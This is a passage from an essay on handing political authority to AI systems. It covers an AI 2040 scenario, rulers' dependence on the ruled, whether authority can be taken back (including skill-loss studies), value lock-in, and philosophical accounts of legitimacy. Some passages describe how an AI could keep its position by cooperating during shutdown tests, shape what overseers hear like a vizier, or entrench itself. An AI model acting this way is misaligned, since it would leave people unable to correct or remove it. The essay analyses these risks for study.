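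In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to ban runaway self-improvement by AI, with ways for each side to check on the other. This delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Researchers use the extra decade to work on alignment, while governments try to spread the technology's benefits and power widely and to keep the changes reversible.

The economy keeps growing during the delay. World output rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70 per cent a year. By the middle of the decade only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work. A "Citizen's Dividend" shares out the gains, so the average person's real wealth also rises about 200-fold.

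Authority therefore passes to AI systems at different speeds under the three meanings. By 2035 machines must be doing most of the economy's work, which gives AI systems great breadth and depth of control, at least over the small decisions involved in production. The two governments still limit AI progress and the number of robots that anyone may build, so they keep final authority. That supremacy comes into question only when superintelligence arrives.

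The AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan gives a date for creating superintelligence but none for transferring authority to it. These are separate decisions, since a government could build a superintelligence and use it as an adviser, although the caseworkers in the benefits office show how much an adviser can decide in practice. By classing the plan as a handover, Teslo implies that people would eventually let AI decide humanity's direction. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after that.

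Other critics have focused on the politics before 2040. One reader who admired the scenario's detail objected that it seems to assume political leaders will, by 2028, see AI much as AI safety researchers do, as a race to superintelligence that cannot be discussed separately from China. The reader wrote that most politicians treat AI and China as unrelated subjects.

The same reader noticed that the scenario never considers the American government taking over the AI companies. The government has legal tools for this, including the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence. Voters who dislike the companies might also reward a candidate who promised a takeover. The reader doubted that a government could believe the warnings about superintelligence and still leave it in private hands. This possibility matters for supremacy as well as for the scenario's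 realism. A government has to control privately owned systems through regulation and inspection. Owning them would give it more direct control, but fewer people outside the government could then resist an order, which creates the danger of an AI-enabled coup.

Another objection is that governments willing to carry out Plan A might also be willing to do something more drastic, such as dismantling the supply chain for AI chips. There would then be no superintelligence to hand authority to. But in a world that had given up AI, a secret project with 100,000 chips might gain a decisive advantage, whereas it would gain only a small one in a world full of legal AI.

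### Whether any ruler can have total control

An old argument holds that nobody ever has total control over a society, because every ruler depends on the people they rule. The French writer Étienne de La Boétie made this argument in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1550. He wrote that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands of his own, and relies on his subjects to see and act for him. They can therefore bring him down without attacking him, by withdrawing their support.

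La Boétie also explained why people go on supporting a tyrant. Five or six people have the tyrant's ear and share in his profits. Six hundred depend on those six, six thousand depend on the six hundred, and so on, until a large part of the country gains from the arrangement or believes it does.

David Hume made a similar argument in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741). He reasoned that the governed are always stronger than their governors, so governments rest only on *opinion*, meaning what people believe about their interests and about who has a right to rule. He allowed that an Egyptian sultan or a Roman emperor might drive ordinary subjects like animals, but the ruler still had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

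On 20 December 1989 Nicolae Ceaușescu controlled Romania's army, secret police and newspapers, and much of its economy. The next day a crowd his officials had assembled in Bucharest jeered him during a speech. On 22 December the army changed sides, and on Christmas Day a firing squad shot him.

Yet for more than twenty years before December 1989, no Romanian had been able to overrule Ceaușescu. A ruler's dependence on the people as a whole doesn't give any one person the power to resist him. Imagine a palace guard of 100 in which a mutiny succeeds if at least 60 join, and the ruler executes the mutineers if fewer do. The ruler depends completely on the guards, but each guard will obey for as long as he expects the others to, even if all 100 want the ruler gone. Dependence makes a human ruler's supremacy conditional, and he can lose it in a week. But it doesn't mean that he has an effective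 rival or superior in the meantime, so if total control means having neither, a dictator can have it for a while.

Ball, Davidson and others argue in effect that automating armies and ministries would make Hume's premise false, because the governed would no longer be the stronger side. A ruler guarded by machines doesn't have to care about the guards' opinions. In the world of *AI 2040*, more than nine in ten Americans would have no paid labour to withdraw by the mid-2030s, so La Boétie's advice to stop serving would mean little to them.

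Machines need electricity, spare parts and repairs, so a ruler with a robot police force might still depend on people who work in power stations and chip factories. But if these people refuse to cooperate, their refusal can take much longer to have an effect than a refusal by human police, who can end a regime within hours by refusing to fire. Suppose a ruler has 10,000 police robots, needs 6,000 to keep order, and loses 2 per cent of the remaining robots each month to wear. If the workers who make replacements go on strike, the ruler can hold out for about 25 months (10,000 × 0.98²⁵ is roughly 6,000). A strike by power workers could take effect sooner, unless the robots also ran the power stations. A useful measure of how close a ruler is to total control is therefore how long they could last if everyone else stopped cooperating.

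A human ruler who automated everything would still depend on the machines' obedience, much as the sultans of Egypt, in Hume's example, depended on their guards, the Mamluks. The sultans bought these slave soldiers young and trained them to be loyal, because free subjects might have loyalties of their own. In 1250 the Mamluks killed the sultan, and Mamluks then ruled Egypt for more than two and a half centuries.

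An AI that ruled through its own copies might not even have that problem, provided the copies shared its aims. Zhou's view that every mind is a coalition gives some reason to doubt that they would. But a quarrel among the copies would return power to people only if one side needed their help. If machines also ran the mines, factories and power stations, neither side would need human labour, and people would no longer have the hold over their ruler that Hume described.

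## Whether authority can be taken back

Suppose the drought goes badly and five of the nine councillors vote to end the water AI's powers. Under the resolution, its authority ends that evening. But the pumps still have to run overnight, and the last engineer who could run them by hand retired three years ago. The council has the *right* to withdraw the AI's authority, but it may lack the *ability* to stop the AI from making decisions and to get the work done some other way.

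Someone can also be able to take authority back without having the right to do so. A technician with a key to the server room can cut the AI off, though nobody has authorised him to. For Bodin, an end date and a right of recall made a ruler a mere trustee, but both concern only the right to take authority back.

*Handoff* (2026), a reference page on an online forum, treats reversibility as one dimension of a handoff, meaning how easily people could undo the handoff if they decided to. This leaves out what comes before the decision, when people have to notice that something is wrong and agree to act.

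### What the ability requires

The councillors have to notice a problem, agree on what to do, find people who can do the work, and get the system to comply. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of completing all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent.

A failure can be harder to notice when the system is good at its job. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control rooms, pointed out that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it. If a water main starts to leak, for example, the AI pumps harder, and the pressure at the taps stays normal until the pumps can go no faster. Bainbridge also cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when little happened on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this,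 because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

People overseeing an AI may also rely on data that leaves out some of those it affects. Chin and colleagues describe a bus company that cuts routes using data from its timetable app, which few elderly passengers use. A council that judged the water AI by complaints sent through an app could also miss elderly residents.

Even if everyone notices a problem, they may not agree about it. A deadlocked government still exists, as Chin and colleagues observe, but it can't set goals. Three councillors might blame the AI for the dry taps, three might blame the weather, and three might represent districts that the AI has treated well. No group would then have five votes. The councillors may also rely on the AI to explain what went wrong, as the oversight committee in *AI 2027* relied on Safer-4.

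The system then has to give up the controls. It might refuse, but the handover can also fail when the AI is obedient. The supplier may hold the passwords, or the fire service's hydrants may depend on software that takes instructions only from the AI. Switching the AI off for an hour every year would expose such problems, but it would reveal less about an AI that was trying to keep its position, because that AI could cooperate during every test. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo notes that the point of no return need not coincide with the visible takeover. People could therefore lose the ability to withdraw authority some time before they realized it.

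Staff skill and AI compliance can partly substitute for each other. A cooperative AI could teach new staff to run the pumps, and staff who already know how could disconnect an uncooperative one. A council that has neither would have great difficulty taking back control.

### Whether people can judge work they no longer do

Bainbridge argued that an expert who has only monitored an automated industrial process for years may have become a beginner again, who overshoots and has to correct the mistake instead of adjusting the process with a few well-timed moves. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily remember what they use often. Operators also have to take over when something unusual has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training because people so rarely have to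 step in.

A commenter on *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* doubts that people could stay competent by reviewing the AI's work, arguing that "evaluation is parasitic on prior execution". People can judge difficult work because they have done comparable work themselves. Reviewing a drought plan gives them practice in judging somebody else's solution, but not in thinking of the options, choosing one under pressure and carrying it out. The commenter adds that people hand over the most demanding decisions first, which are the ones that built their judgement. Their reviews may still sound competent long after they have lost the ability to write such a plan.

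This can't be true of all judging, since diners recognise a bad meal without being able to cook, and anyone can check a finished sudoku. The argument is much stronger where results come late or have many possible causes, as with a reservoir policy that might need ten dry summers to test. A reviewer then has to assess the reasoning because there is no result to look at. Bainbridge also pointed out that if an organisation uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, it isn't clear how a human monitor should decide which of the computer's decisions to reject.

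### Evidence of skill loss

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

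The study was observational, so something other than lost skill might explain the fall. Zhou (2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist and not the essayist quoted earlier, notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the earlier and later patients differed. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can greatly affect what they find. However, the fall is more striking because the later group had a larger share of men, who have more adenomas, so the detection rate should have gone up.

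*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant fall in two secondary measures. This is weaker evidence against a loss of skill than it seems. The number of adenomas found per examination fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the drop only narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas stayed the same, but these were so rare that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

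A later Norwegian trial found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had the AI, while they used it, and after its removal. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
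|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the AI's removal differed significantly from its rate at the start. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some examinations when they did the unassisted ones, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. The loss might therefore be temporary.

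The Norwegian result also offers limited reassurance. The experienced doctors found no more with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The statistical uncertainty for that group is also large enough that the data are compatible with a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) classes the Polish finding as a "signal" and concludes that nobody has established how large or lasting such effects are.

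Randomised experiments give firmer evidence about cause, but over much shorter periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people solved fraction problems online, some with an AI assistant that was removed without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57 per cent of those three and the control group 74 per cent. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants in the AI group could stay in by having the AI solve them. A second experiment corrected for this by testing participants beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent.

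Ten minutes is too short for most people to forget how to do fractions. Liu and colleagues think people got used to instant answers and became less willing to persist, although in the second experiment the AI group did not skip significantly more problems. Those who mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who asked for hints. People chose how to use the AI, so the gap may partly reflect existing differences between the two groups.

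Other experiments also suggest that the way people use AI matters:

- *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers learned something new. Those with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a later test without it, and the ones who delegated the work to the AI did worst.
- *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found no significant loss from having an AI assistant. Feedback that made learners reflect on their own thinking led them to hand over fewer whole answers, and they did better afterwards.
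- In a study of high-school mathematics summarised in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), unrestricted AI help improved practice but lowered later unaided scores. A tutor that gave structured help avoided most of the harm.

Most of these people were learning a skill, so the experiments mainly show that AI can keep people from acquiring one. That could be a bigger obstacle to taking authority back than experts getting rusty. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The Polish doctors were still doing colonoscopies every week, and none of this research has tested people who gave up a job entirely for years, as a city's engineers might after a handover.

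### Handback and the institutions it would need

AI systems might also return decisions to people voluntarily. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* calls this *handback* and suggests several reasons for it. The AIs might conclude that the handoff was a mistake by human standards, perhaps because too few people had agreed to it or because the danger that prompted it was smaller than it had seemed. They might finish a limited job, such as preventing coups while the world got through a dangerous period, and return control before the next phase. They might need to become more capable to go further, but be unable to ensure they would stay trustworthy. Or they might discover that their values were wrong but still be honest enough to step down.

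According to the essay, authority is likely enough to be handed back that people shouldn't dismantle their decision-making institutions in the meantime. Redwood Research similarly wants AI systems to deal with the immediate risks while "preserving option value". Keeping a parliament that might never govern again is a small burden compared with having to create one in a hurry.

The commenter who doubted that reviewing is enough replied that institutions can remain "intact on paper" and still lose the competence to take over. In the essay, people only advise the AIs during the handoff, by answering questions, explaining their own values and commenting on proposals. If the AIs do well, no crisis reveals what people have forgotten, and paying people to keep practising seems increasingly wasteful.

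Britain met a mild version of this problem when it left the European Union. European institutions had negotiated its trade agreements since 1973, and when Britain voted to leave in 2016 it had very few experienced trade negotiators. It had to recruit and train new ones, and it hired New Zealand's former ambassador to the World Trade Organization to lead the work. Britain could hire from abroad because other countries still negotiated for themselves. If every government had handed its trade talks to AI, Britain would have had no experienced negotiators to hire.

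An AI may also be less likely to hand back control if people have lost the skills they would need. An AI that cared about the city would hesitate to return the water supply to people who might poison it by accident, and its reason to hesitate would grow stronger as people lost more of their skills.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or having them practice on a simulator if that was impractical. The council could have its engineers run the network for two weeks a year, with the AI stepping in only to prevent danger. Bainbridge also pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of. An equivalent for a parliament is harder to find. A mock budget debate wouldn't teach its members much about deciding under pressure, because no money would be at stake.

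### What could make a loss of control permanent

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) ranks scenarios in which people lose control of AI by *severity* and *persistence*. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI from doing more harm and to interrupt the harm it has already started. If the water AI opens the gates of a dam, people have to stop it from doing anything else harmful and close the gates before the flood reaches the town. The difficulty of rebuilding the town afterwards doesn't count towards persistence.

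They distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A *deviation* does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is hard, and perhaps very costly, to contain. *Strict* loss of control has the most severe and permanent outcome possible, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues found only 12 scenarios in 130 works that were concrete enough to plot. They measured severity by estimated economic damage and used the same figure for persistence because the sources contained so little information about it. Every scenario therefore has the same score on both axes, and the graph can't show a severe but brief event, such as a one-day blackout across a continent, or a mild one that lasts forever. They also left out human disempowerment as too uncertain. A peaceful handover that made everyone rich would have no place on the graph, even if it were permanent.

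Stead and Hobbs are more helpful for that kind of case, because they ask what stops people from contesting an arrangement. They name five mechanisms that could entrench a leader who gained power through AI:

- *Unitary leadership*: the leader acts through loyal AI and no longer needs generals or officials who could stage a coup.
- *Human redundancy*: people can't use their labour or cooperation as leverage, because nobody needs it.
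- *Entrenched superiority*: the leader's AI keeps improving itself, so rival countries or companies never catch up.
- *Values lock-in*: the AI keeps its values when leaders die and society changes its mind.
- *Technological dependency*: society can't function without the AI, or the alternatives have disappeared.

Most of these would also protect an AI that ruled for itself. Unlike the others, technological dependency doesn't require anyone to want to stay in power. The city could become dependent on its water AI just by letting its engineers retire.

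*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the fullest account of values lock-in. Human institutions change partly because their members die, change their minds and disagree about what the founders meant. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove these causes. An institution could store its goals as a complete AI system that understands them, instead of relying on a written constitution alone. When a new question came up, the institution could consult a fresh copy of the original system. It could also regularly reset its working AIs to keep their aims from drifting.

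Stored data can decay too, but comparing copies can correct the errors. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corruption every year, and the institution compares the copies annually and restores the majority version. A single copy would last about 1,000 years on average. With three copies, the data would be lost only if two failed in the same year, which would happen about once in 330,000 years. With five, three would have to fail in the same year, which would happen about once in 100 million years. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, so they don't cover an attacker with access to all five, who could change them in an afternoon.

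Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could pursue almost any goals for millions of years, and possibly trillions. This would require people to be able to give an AI the intended goals, and the institution to have enough economic and military power to defeat any challenger. That such an institution is possible doesn't imply that anyone will build one. The same methods could protect people's ability to withdraw authority if one of the institution's fixed goals was to step down whenever a majority voted for it.

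### A handover that people could reverse but never do

A handover of authority to AI is permanent if people would fail to reverse it even if they tried. The fact that it has lasted doesn't make it permanent. Two societies could live under AI for a thousand years with identical histories, and only one of them might be unable to take back authority.

Whether authority that people never try to take back is permanent depends largely on why they don't try. Suppose they review the arrangement every ten years, hear from advisers who don't depend on the AI, and vote to keep it. Even after a hundred such votes, it would be misleading to call the AI's authority permanent, because people chose to renew it each time.

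People might also leave an AI in charge because taking the work back doesn't benefit the officials who would have to decide to do it. Suppose the water AI's choices cost the city £1 million a year more than the council's would have, and councillors count only the costs and savings within their own four-year term. At first, taking the work back costs £3 million, so a council that acts immediately comes out £1 million ahead. Once the experienced engineers have retired, it costs £5 million, so any later council that acts loses £1 million over its term. None of these later councils will act, even though they could and the city would come out £15 million ahead over twenty years. People could still change this, for example by having a higher level of government pay for the new staff, so the handover is entrenched but not strictly permanent.

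The hardest case is one where the AI influences whether people want to take authority back. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo imagines a kingdom whose policies an observer could predict only by understanding the vizier's mind rather than the king's. The king can dismiss the vizier at any time, and he still controls the appointment if he hears from the vizier's enemies before deciding to keep him. But if the vizier decides whom the king hears from, the king will probably never want to dismiss him, so his power to do so makes no practical difference. An AI that supplied all of a society's news and advice would be in the vizier's position.

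Disuse can also make a reversible arrangement irreversible. British monarchs still have the formal right to refuse assent to a bill that Parliament has passed, but none has done so since Queen Anne in 1708. A king who refused assent against his ministers' wishes today would probably have to back down, and he might lose the throne.

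## Whether an AI can have authority or only power

British monarchs have kept a right they can hardly use. An AI might be in the opposite position, able to decide what happens in a country without having any right to do so.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a gunman who orders a clerk to hand over money. The clerk is *obliged* to obey, since he may die if he doesn't, but he has no *obligation* to, and nobody would blame him for pressing the alarm. In the same way, an AI that controlled a city's electricity could oblige the residents to do a great deal without their having any obligation to obey. Good intentions wouldn't create that obligation, just as a gunman who gave the money to a hospital would still have had no right to take it.

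People can also recognise a right that doesn't exist. Many French subjects obeyed their king because they believed God had appointed him, but their belief didn't make it true. Philosophers call authority *de facto* if people accept it, and *legitimate* if its holder has the right to decide. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) notes that philosophers of law, following Joseph Raz, commonly think of an authority as someone who issues directives and claims the right to do so. A tax office makes that claim, unlike a gunman. A programmer could easily make an AI print the claim, so the important question is whether the claim could be true of an AI.

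Lazar holds that power over others has to pass three tests: what it is used for, how its holder uses it, and who holds it. During the Covid pandemic, Google and Apple built the system that contact-tracing apps needed to work properly on most phones. They chose a design that protected privacy but couldn't add to the health authorities' own tracing. Lazar objects that two companies made this decision for everyone, when it belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries. He sets aside whether the companies struck the right balance.

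### Raz's service conception

Raz gave the best-known account of when a claim to authority is true in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On his *service conception*, authorities exist to serve the people they direct. Those people already have reasons to act, such as not wanting the reservoir to run dry. An authority is legitimate over them if they would follow those reasons better by obeying its directives than by judging for themselves.

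Suppose a housing inspector working alone is right about 80 flats out of 100, and an AI is right about 95. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree about 23 flats, and the AI will be right about 19 of those. If the inspector always follows the AI, she gets 95 right. If she treats its verdict as just another opinion and follows it in a random half of the disagreements, she gets about 88 right. She could beat 95 only by recognising some of the four flats where she is right and the AI is wrong.

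This is why Raz thought that a legitimate directive should replace people's own weighing of the reasons, not just be added to it. He left room for an exception when a mistake is obvious without redoing the work. For example, if a long column of figures contains exactly one fraction, anyone can see without adding it up that a whole-number total is wrong.

On Raz's account, an AI that decides better than officials therefore has a serious case for authority, but only over particular people on particular matters. He thought that the government's judgement on the safety of drugs might not bind an expert pharmacologist, because she wouldn't do better by following it. In the same way, a water AI might have authority over most gardeners about when to use a hose, but none over a hydrologist who knew the river better, and none over anybody about schools. An AI could gain a great deal of authority this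 way, but no single act would give it a general right to rule.

Deciding better than officials doesn't give an AI authority either if people still follow the officials. When a town floods, an AI might work out a better evacuation plan than the fire brigade's, but a driver who follows it may meet traffic head-on if everyone else follows the fire brigade. Raz accepted that an authority that has to coordinate people needs the power to do so. So although power doesn't amount to authority, an AI without power could not have authority over matters that require coordination.

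Raz also limited his test to matters where acting correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. A computer might choose better husbands than women choose for themselves, but that would not give it the authority to arrange marriages. Raz was writing about individuals, though one can extend the idea to peoples. In 1905 Henry Campbell-Bannerman, who became Britain's prime minister a few days later, said that good government could never be a substitute for government by the people themselves. Colonies that chose independence often agreed, even where they expected worse administration at first.

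A defender of AI government can reply that most public decisions are nothing like decisions about marriage. Hardly anyone feels a need to decide personally how much chlorine goes into the water, for example. That reply seems right for much of what government does, so the limit applies mainly to choosing its aims.

It is harder to establish that the AI decides better. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that Raz's account works only while people can judge an authority's record for themselves. They can judge a central bank, because legislators and their economists can see whether inflation is near the target. A superintelligence might change so much that nobody could estimate what would have happened without it, and it might also influence the figures used to judge it. Rost considers results the strongest ground for AI government but sees a regress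 in it, because people need measures to check the results, and the AI may be the only one able to tell whether those measures still capture what people care about.

### Why knowing best doesn't make anyone boss

The philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing best does not by itself give someone the right to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), his answer to a would-be ruler is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know what her patient should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to force him to eat it. Estlund adds that the right to compel people must rest on grounds acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the relevant experts are.

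Twenty years of accurate forecasts might end that disagreement about forecasting, but not about which aims to choose.

Estlund's own book contains a better reply. After a plane crash, a flight attendant tells an uninjured passenger to help her with the wounded, and he refuses to accept her orders. Estlund thinks she has authority over him anyway, because his refusal is wrong and a wrongful refusal doesn't release him from that authority. An AI that knew how to get people out of a burning district might have authority over them for the same reason. But the flight attendant's authority lasts only as long as the emergency and depends on refusal being plainly wrong, and neither condition holds when someone refuses to let an AI set tax rates for the next thirty years.

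Estlund's question also leaves open the possibility that an AI could gain authority in an ordinary way, by being appointed. Competence alone doesn't give anyone authority, but a legislature appoints central bankers partly because they are competent. Whoever appointed an AI would need the right to do so.

### The kindly master

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, and a person is dominated if somebody else is able to interfere with her at will. A slave with a kind master may go for years without an order he minds, but he is still unfree because he lives as he likes only while the master allows it. People under a benevolent AI that nobody could overrule would be unfree for the same reason, even if it treated them well and made good decisions.

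Pettit's usual remedy for domination is to reform institutions so that the people subject to them can challenge and direct whoever holds power. Rost doubts this would work on a superintelligence. If the domination comes from the superintelligence's greater ability, a new oversight committee would find it as hard to challenge and direct as the old one did.

Thomas Simpson gives the strongest reply in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). Any sufficiently large group of citizens could gang up on any one of us, and no constitution can remove that possibility, because the people who would have to enforce it might join them. If the mere ability to interfere destroys freedom, nobody has ever been free. Republicans can answer that a scattered crowd that has never agreed on anything isn't an agent and so can't be a master. Even if this answer works for crowds, it offers little reassurance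 about AI, since ten thousand copies of one model might act together without first agreeing on anything.

A more moderate view is that the *risk* of interference reduces freedom. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines liberty as protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it. On this definition, an AI with a 1 in 10,000 chance of wronging a citizen in any year could leave her freer than a human government with a 1 in 100 chance. But Lazar also values *relational equality*, meaning that people live together as moral equals, and he thinks one-way power strains it however well the powerful behave. A kindly master would therefore strain it even if he were very unlikely to do any harm.

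### Decisions that people can neither follow nor contest

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean government that relies on algorithms. He distinguishes the worry that officials may collect and use people's data without their knowledge (*hiddenness*) from the worry that an algorithm may be too complex for anyone to follow how it reaches its results (*opacity*). Opacity is his main concern. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in and understand them, and that better algorithms tend to reduce people's opportunities to do either.

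He is pessimistic about both resisting such systems and accommodating them by enhancing people's minds or giving citizens their own algorithms. Resistance may mean giving up better decisions, and a citizen who relies on a second algorithm to interpret the first may understand neither.

People outside philosophy now raise this concern too. Castro reports that Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that increasingly autonomous systems could "make decisions that people no longer understand or control".

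Wisconsin's Supreme Court dealt with a mild case in *State v. Loomis* (2016). When sentencing Eric Loomis, a judge had consulted COMPAS, a program that scores how likely offenders are to commit another crime. The company that owned it kept its workings secret. The court let judges keep using such scores if they received written warnings about the program's limits and if the score didn't determine the sentence. As Rost notes, COMPAS wasn't beyond human understanding. Its owner could have explained it. Later research found that it predicted no better than untrained volunteers given a few facts about each offender.

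The best reply to Danaher is that human decisions are often opaque too. A judge's written reasons may not be the ones that moved her, and nobody can inspect her brain to check. A person can also contest a decision without understanding how it was reached. A claimant who loses her benefit because she is wrongly recorded as employed can produce a letter from her former employer, whether the decision came from a clerk, a formula or a neural network. Nor does understanding a decision guarantee a fair chance to contest it. Anybody could follow Robodebt's arithmetic, yet hundreds of thousands of people received unlawful demands for repayment.

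That reply is convincing for decisions about facts that a claimant can check, but weaker for policy. When a government closes a hospital, the people affected can question its reasons, because the minister and the public think in roughly the same way. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see, which better tools may reveal, from reasoning that they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. A superintelligence limited to reasons people could follow might be much less useful to consult.

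Lazar requires that reasonably competent members of a community be able to tell *that* their rulers govern them legitimately and with proper authority, which takes less than complete understanding. They might be able to tell this if they know who authorised the AI, what rules bind it and whether independent tests confirm that it follows them. An AI could meet that standard without making every step of its reasoning public, though someone would have to be able to run the tests.

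### Alexander, Teslo and Amodei

Alexander defends handover by treating the state as a service provider that people may automate if a machine would provide the services better. This is persuasive for much of what states do, such as renewing passports, because few people would feel less free if software did it.

The argument resembles Raz's but leaves out his limit. A state also differs from a telephone company, which customers can leave and which can't imprison them for declining its services. A state makes people pay for things they voted against, and good service alone isn't enough to give it the right to do that. People also use the state to decide which services they want, and Alexander's godlike AI would make that decision too.

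Alexander could reply that a fully aligned AI would know how much people care about deciding for themselves, and would leave them plenty to decide. This would satisfy Raz's limit in practice but not Pettit, because people would still need the AI's permission to govern themselves.

Teslo fears that even a handover that went well would turn people into "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer direct. She means more than the influence people have through voting, which is small because one vote among 150 million almost never changes an election. Teslo (2026) points out in *Building an unpopular world* that millions of Americans run the banks, sit on juries, operate the power plants and keep the water clean, and that this work gives them influence over the country's future. Mowshowitz quotes her as saying that technology's stated goal is now, for the first time, to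 reduce human agency. That is an overstatement, because the companies publicly state the opposite, but full automation may well have that effect.

Amodei's statement that society must never trade legitimacy for efficiency is closest to Estlund's view, because it makes the right to decide independent of who decides best. Read strictly, it could lead to many deaths, for example if parliament took three weeks to order a lockdown that an AI would have ordered on the first day. Democracies commonly reduce such delays by passing laws that authorise fast action in advance, within limits, and reviewing the action afterwards. An AI that acted under such a law would remain subject to the democratic processes that Amodei wants to protect.

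Rost describes how this could still go wrong. A legislature sees the AI do well in one field and grants it another, then another. Voters' representatives approve every grant, but the legislature ends up with little left to decide. Each grant would meet Amodei's condition, so it matters a good deal whether people could still reverse all of them.

### What consent would require

If an AI can't become a legitimate ruler just by ruling well, the obvious alternative is for people to consent to its rule. The first difficulty is deciding whose consent counts. If the United States held a referendum on handing the world to an AI, with the same turnout as its 2024 presidential election, about 78 million votes would carry it, which is roughly 1 per cent of humanity. Requiring everyone's consent would go too far in the other direction, because any one person could block it. Zhou has already refused,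 writing "I do not consent" and hoping that if others hand control to a machine, it will remember such words and give control back.

Some defenders of handover might appeal to what people would agree to if they knew more and had thought for longer. Zhou denies that anyone has a single coherent will that more thought would reveal. Even if he is wrong, predicting that someone would agree is a poor substitute for asking them. A surgeon who correctly predicts that a patient would choose an operation still needs the patient's consent if the patient is awake.

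How people agree also matters. They need a real alternative, and some of their information has to come from sources other than the AI and the company selling it. If Mowshowitz is right that the only workable alternative to handover is not building superintelligence, a fair ballot would have to include that option. If the vote came after somebody had built it, people could only choose between handing over control and losing it anyway, much like a patient choosing between surgery and death. A patient can validly consent under that pressure, but his consent looks much more doubtful if the surgeon caused the disease.

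*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) studied *losers' consent*, which is whether people who don't get what they wanted still accept the decision as fair. An AI interviewer collected people's experiences of policy issues, and a display showed these alongside the predicted support for each policy. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, all of whom saw decisions go against their stated preferences, using the display made the decisions seem more legitimate. This is encouraging for democratic uses of AI, but such a tool might also lead people to accept unfair decisions.

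Whether the consent is renewable may matter most, because those who gave it will die. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume mocked the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Everyone born after a permanent handover to AI would be in that man's position. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that period. A grant of authority to AI could expire in the same way unless people renewed it. Hobbes's subjects get no chance to reconsider, because they authorise in advance everything the sovereign will do.

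Some philosophers think rulers can be legitimate even if nobody chose them. On the *fiduciary* theory that Rost discusses, a state is like a guardian, whose authority comes from a duty to act in someone else's interest. Children don't choose their guardians, and the theory likewise doesn't require people to consent to a ruler at the start, though somebody must still be able to remove a bad one.

### What people say in surveys

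Support for political rule by AI was quite high in a poll of 1,496 likely American voters under 40, taken between 31 October and 2 November 2025. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) gives the wording and the answers, with a margin of error of 3 points:

| If AI continues to improve, would you support giving an advanced AI system the authority to... | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
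| control most public policy decisions, taking power from most human lawmakers | 41% | 49% | 10% |
| determine people's rights, under a revised Constitution | 36% | 56% | 9% |
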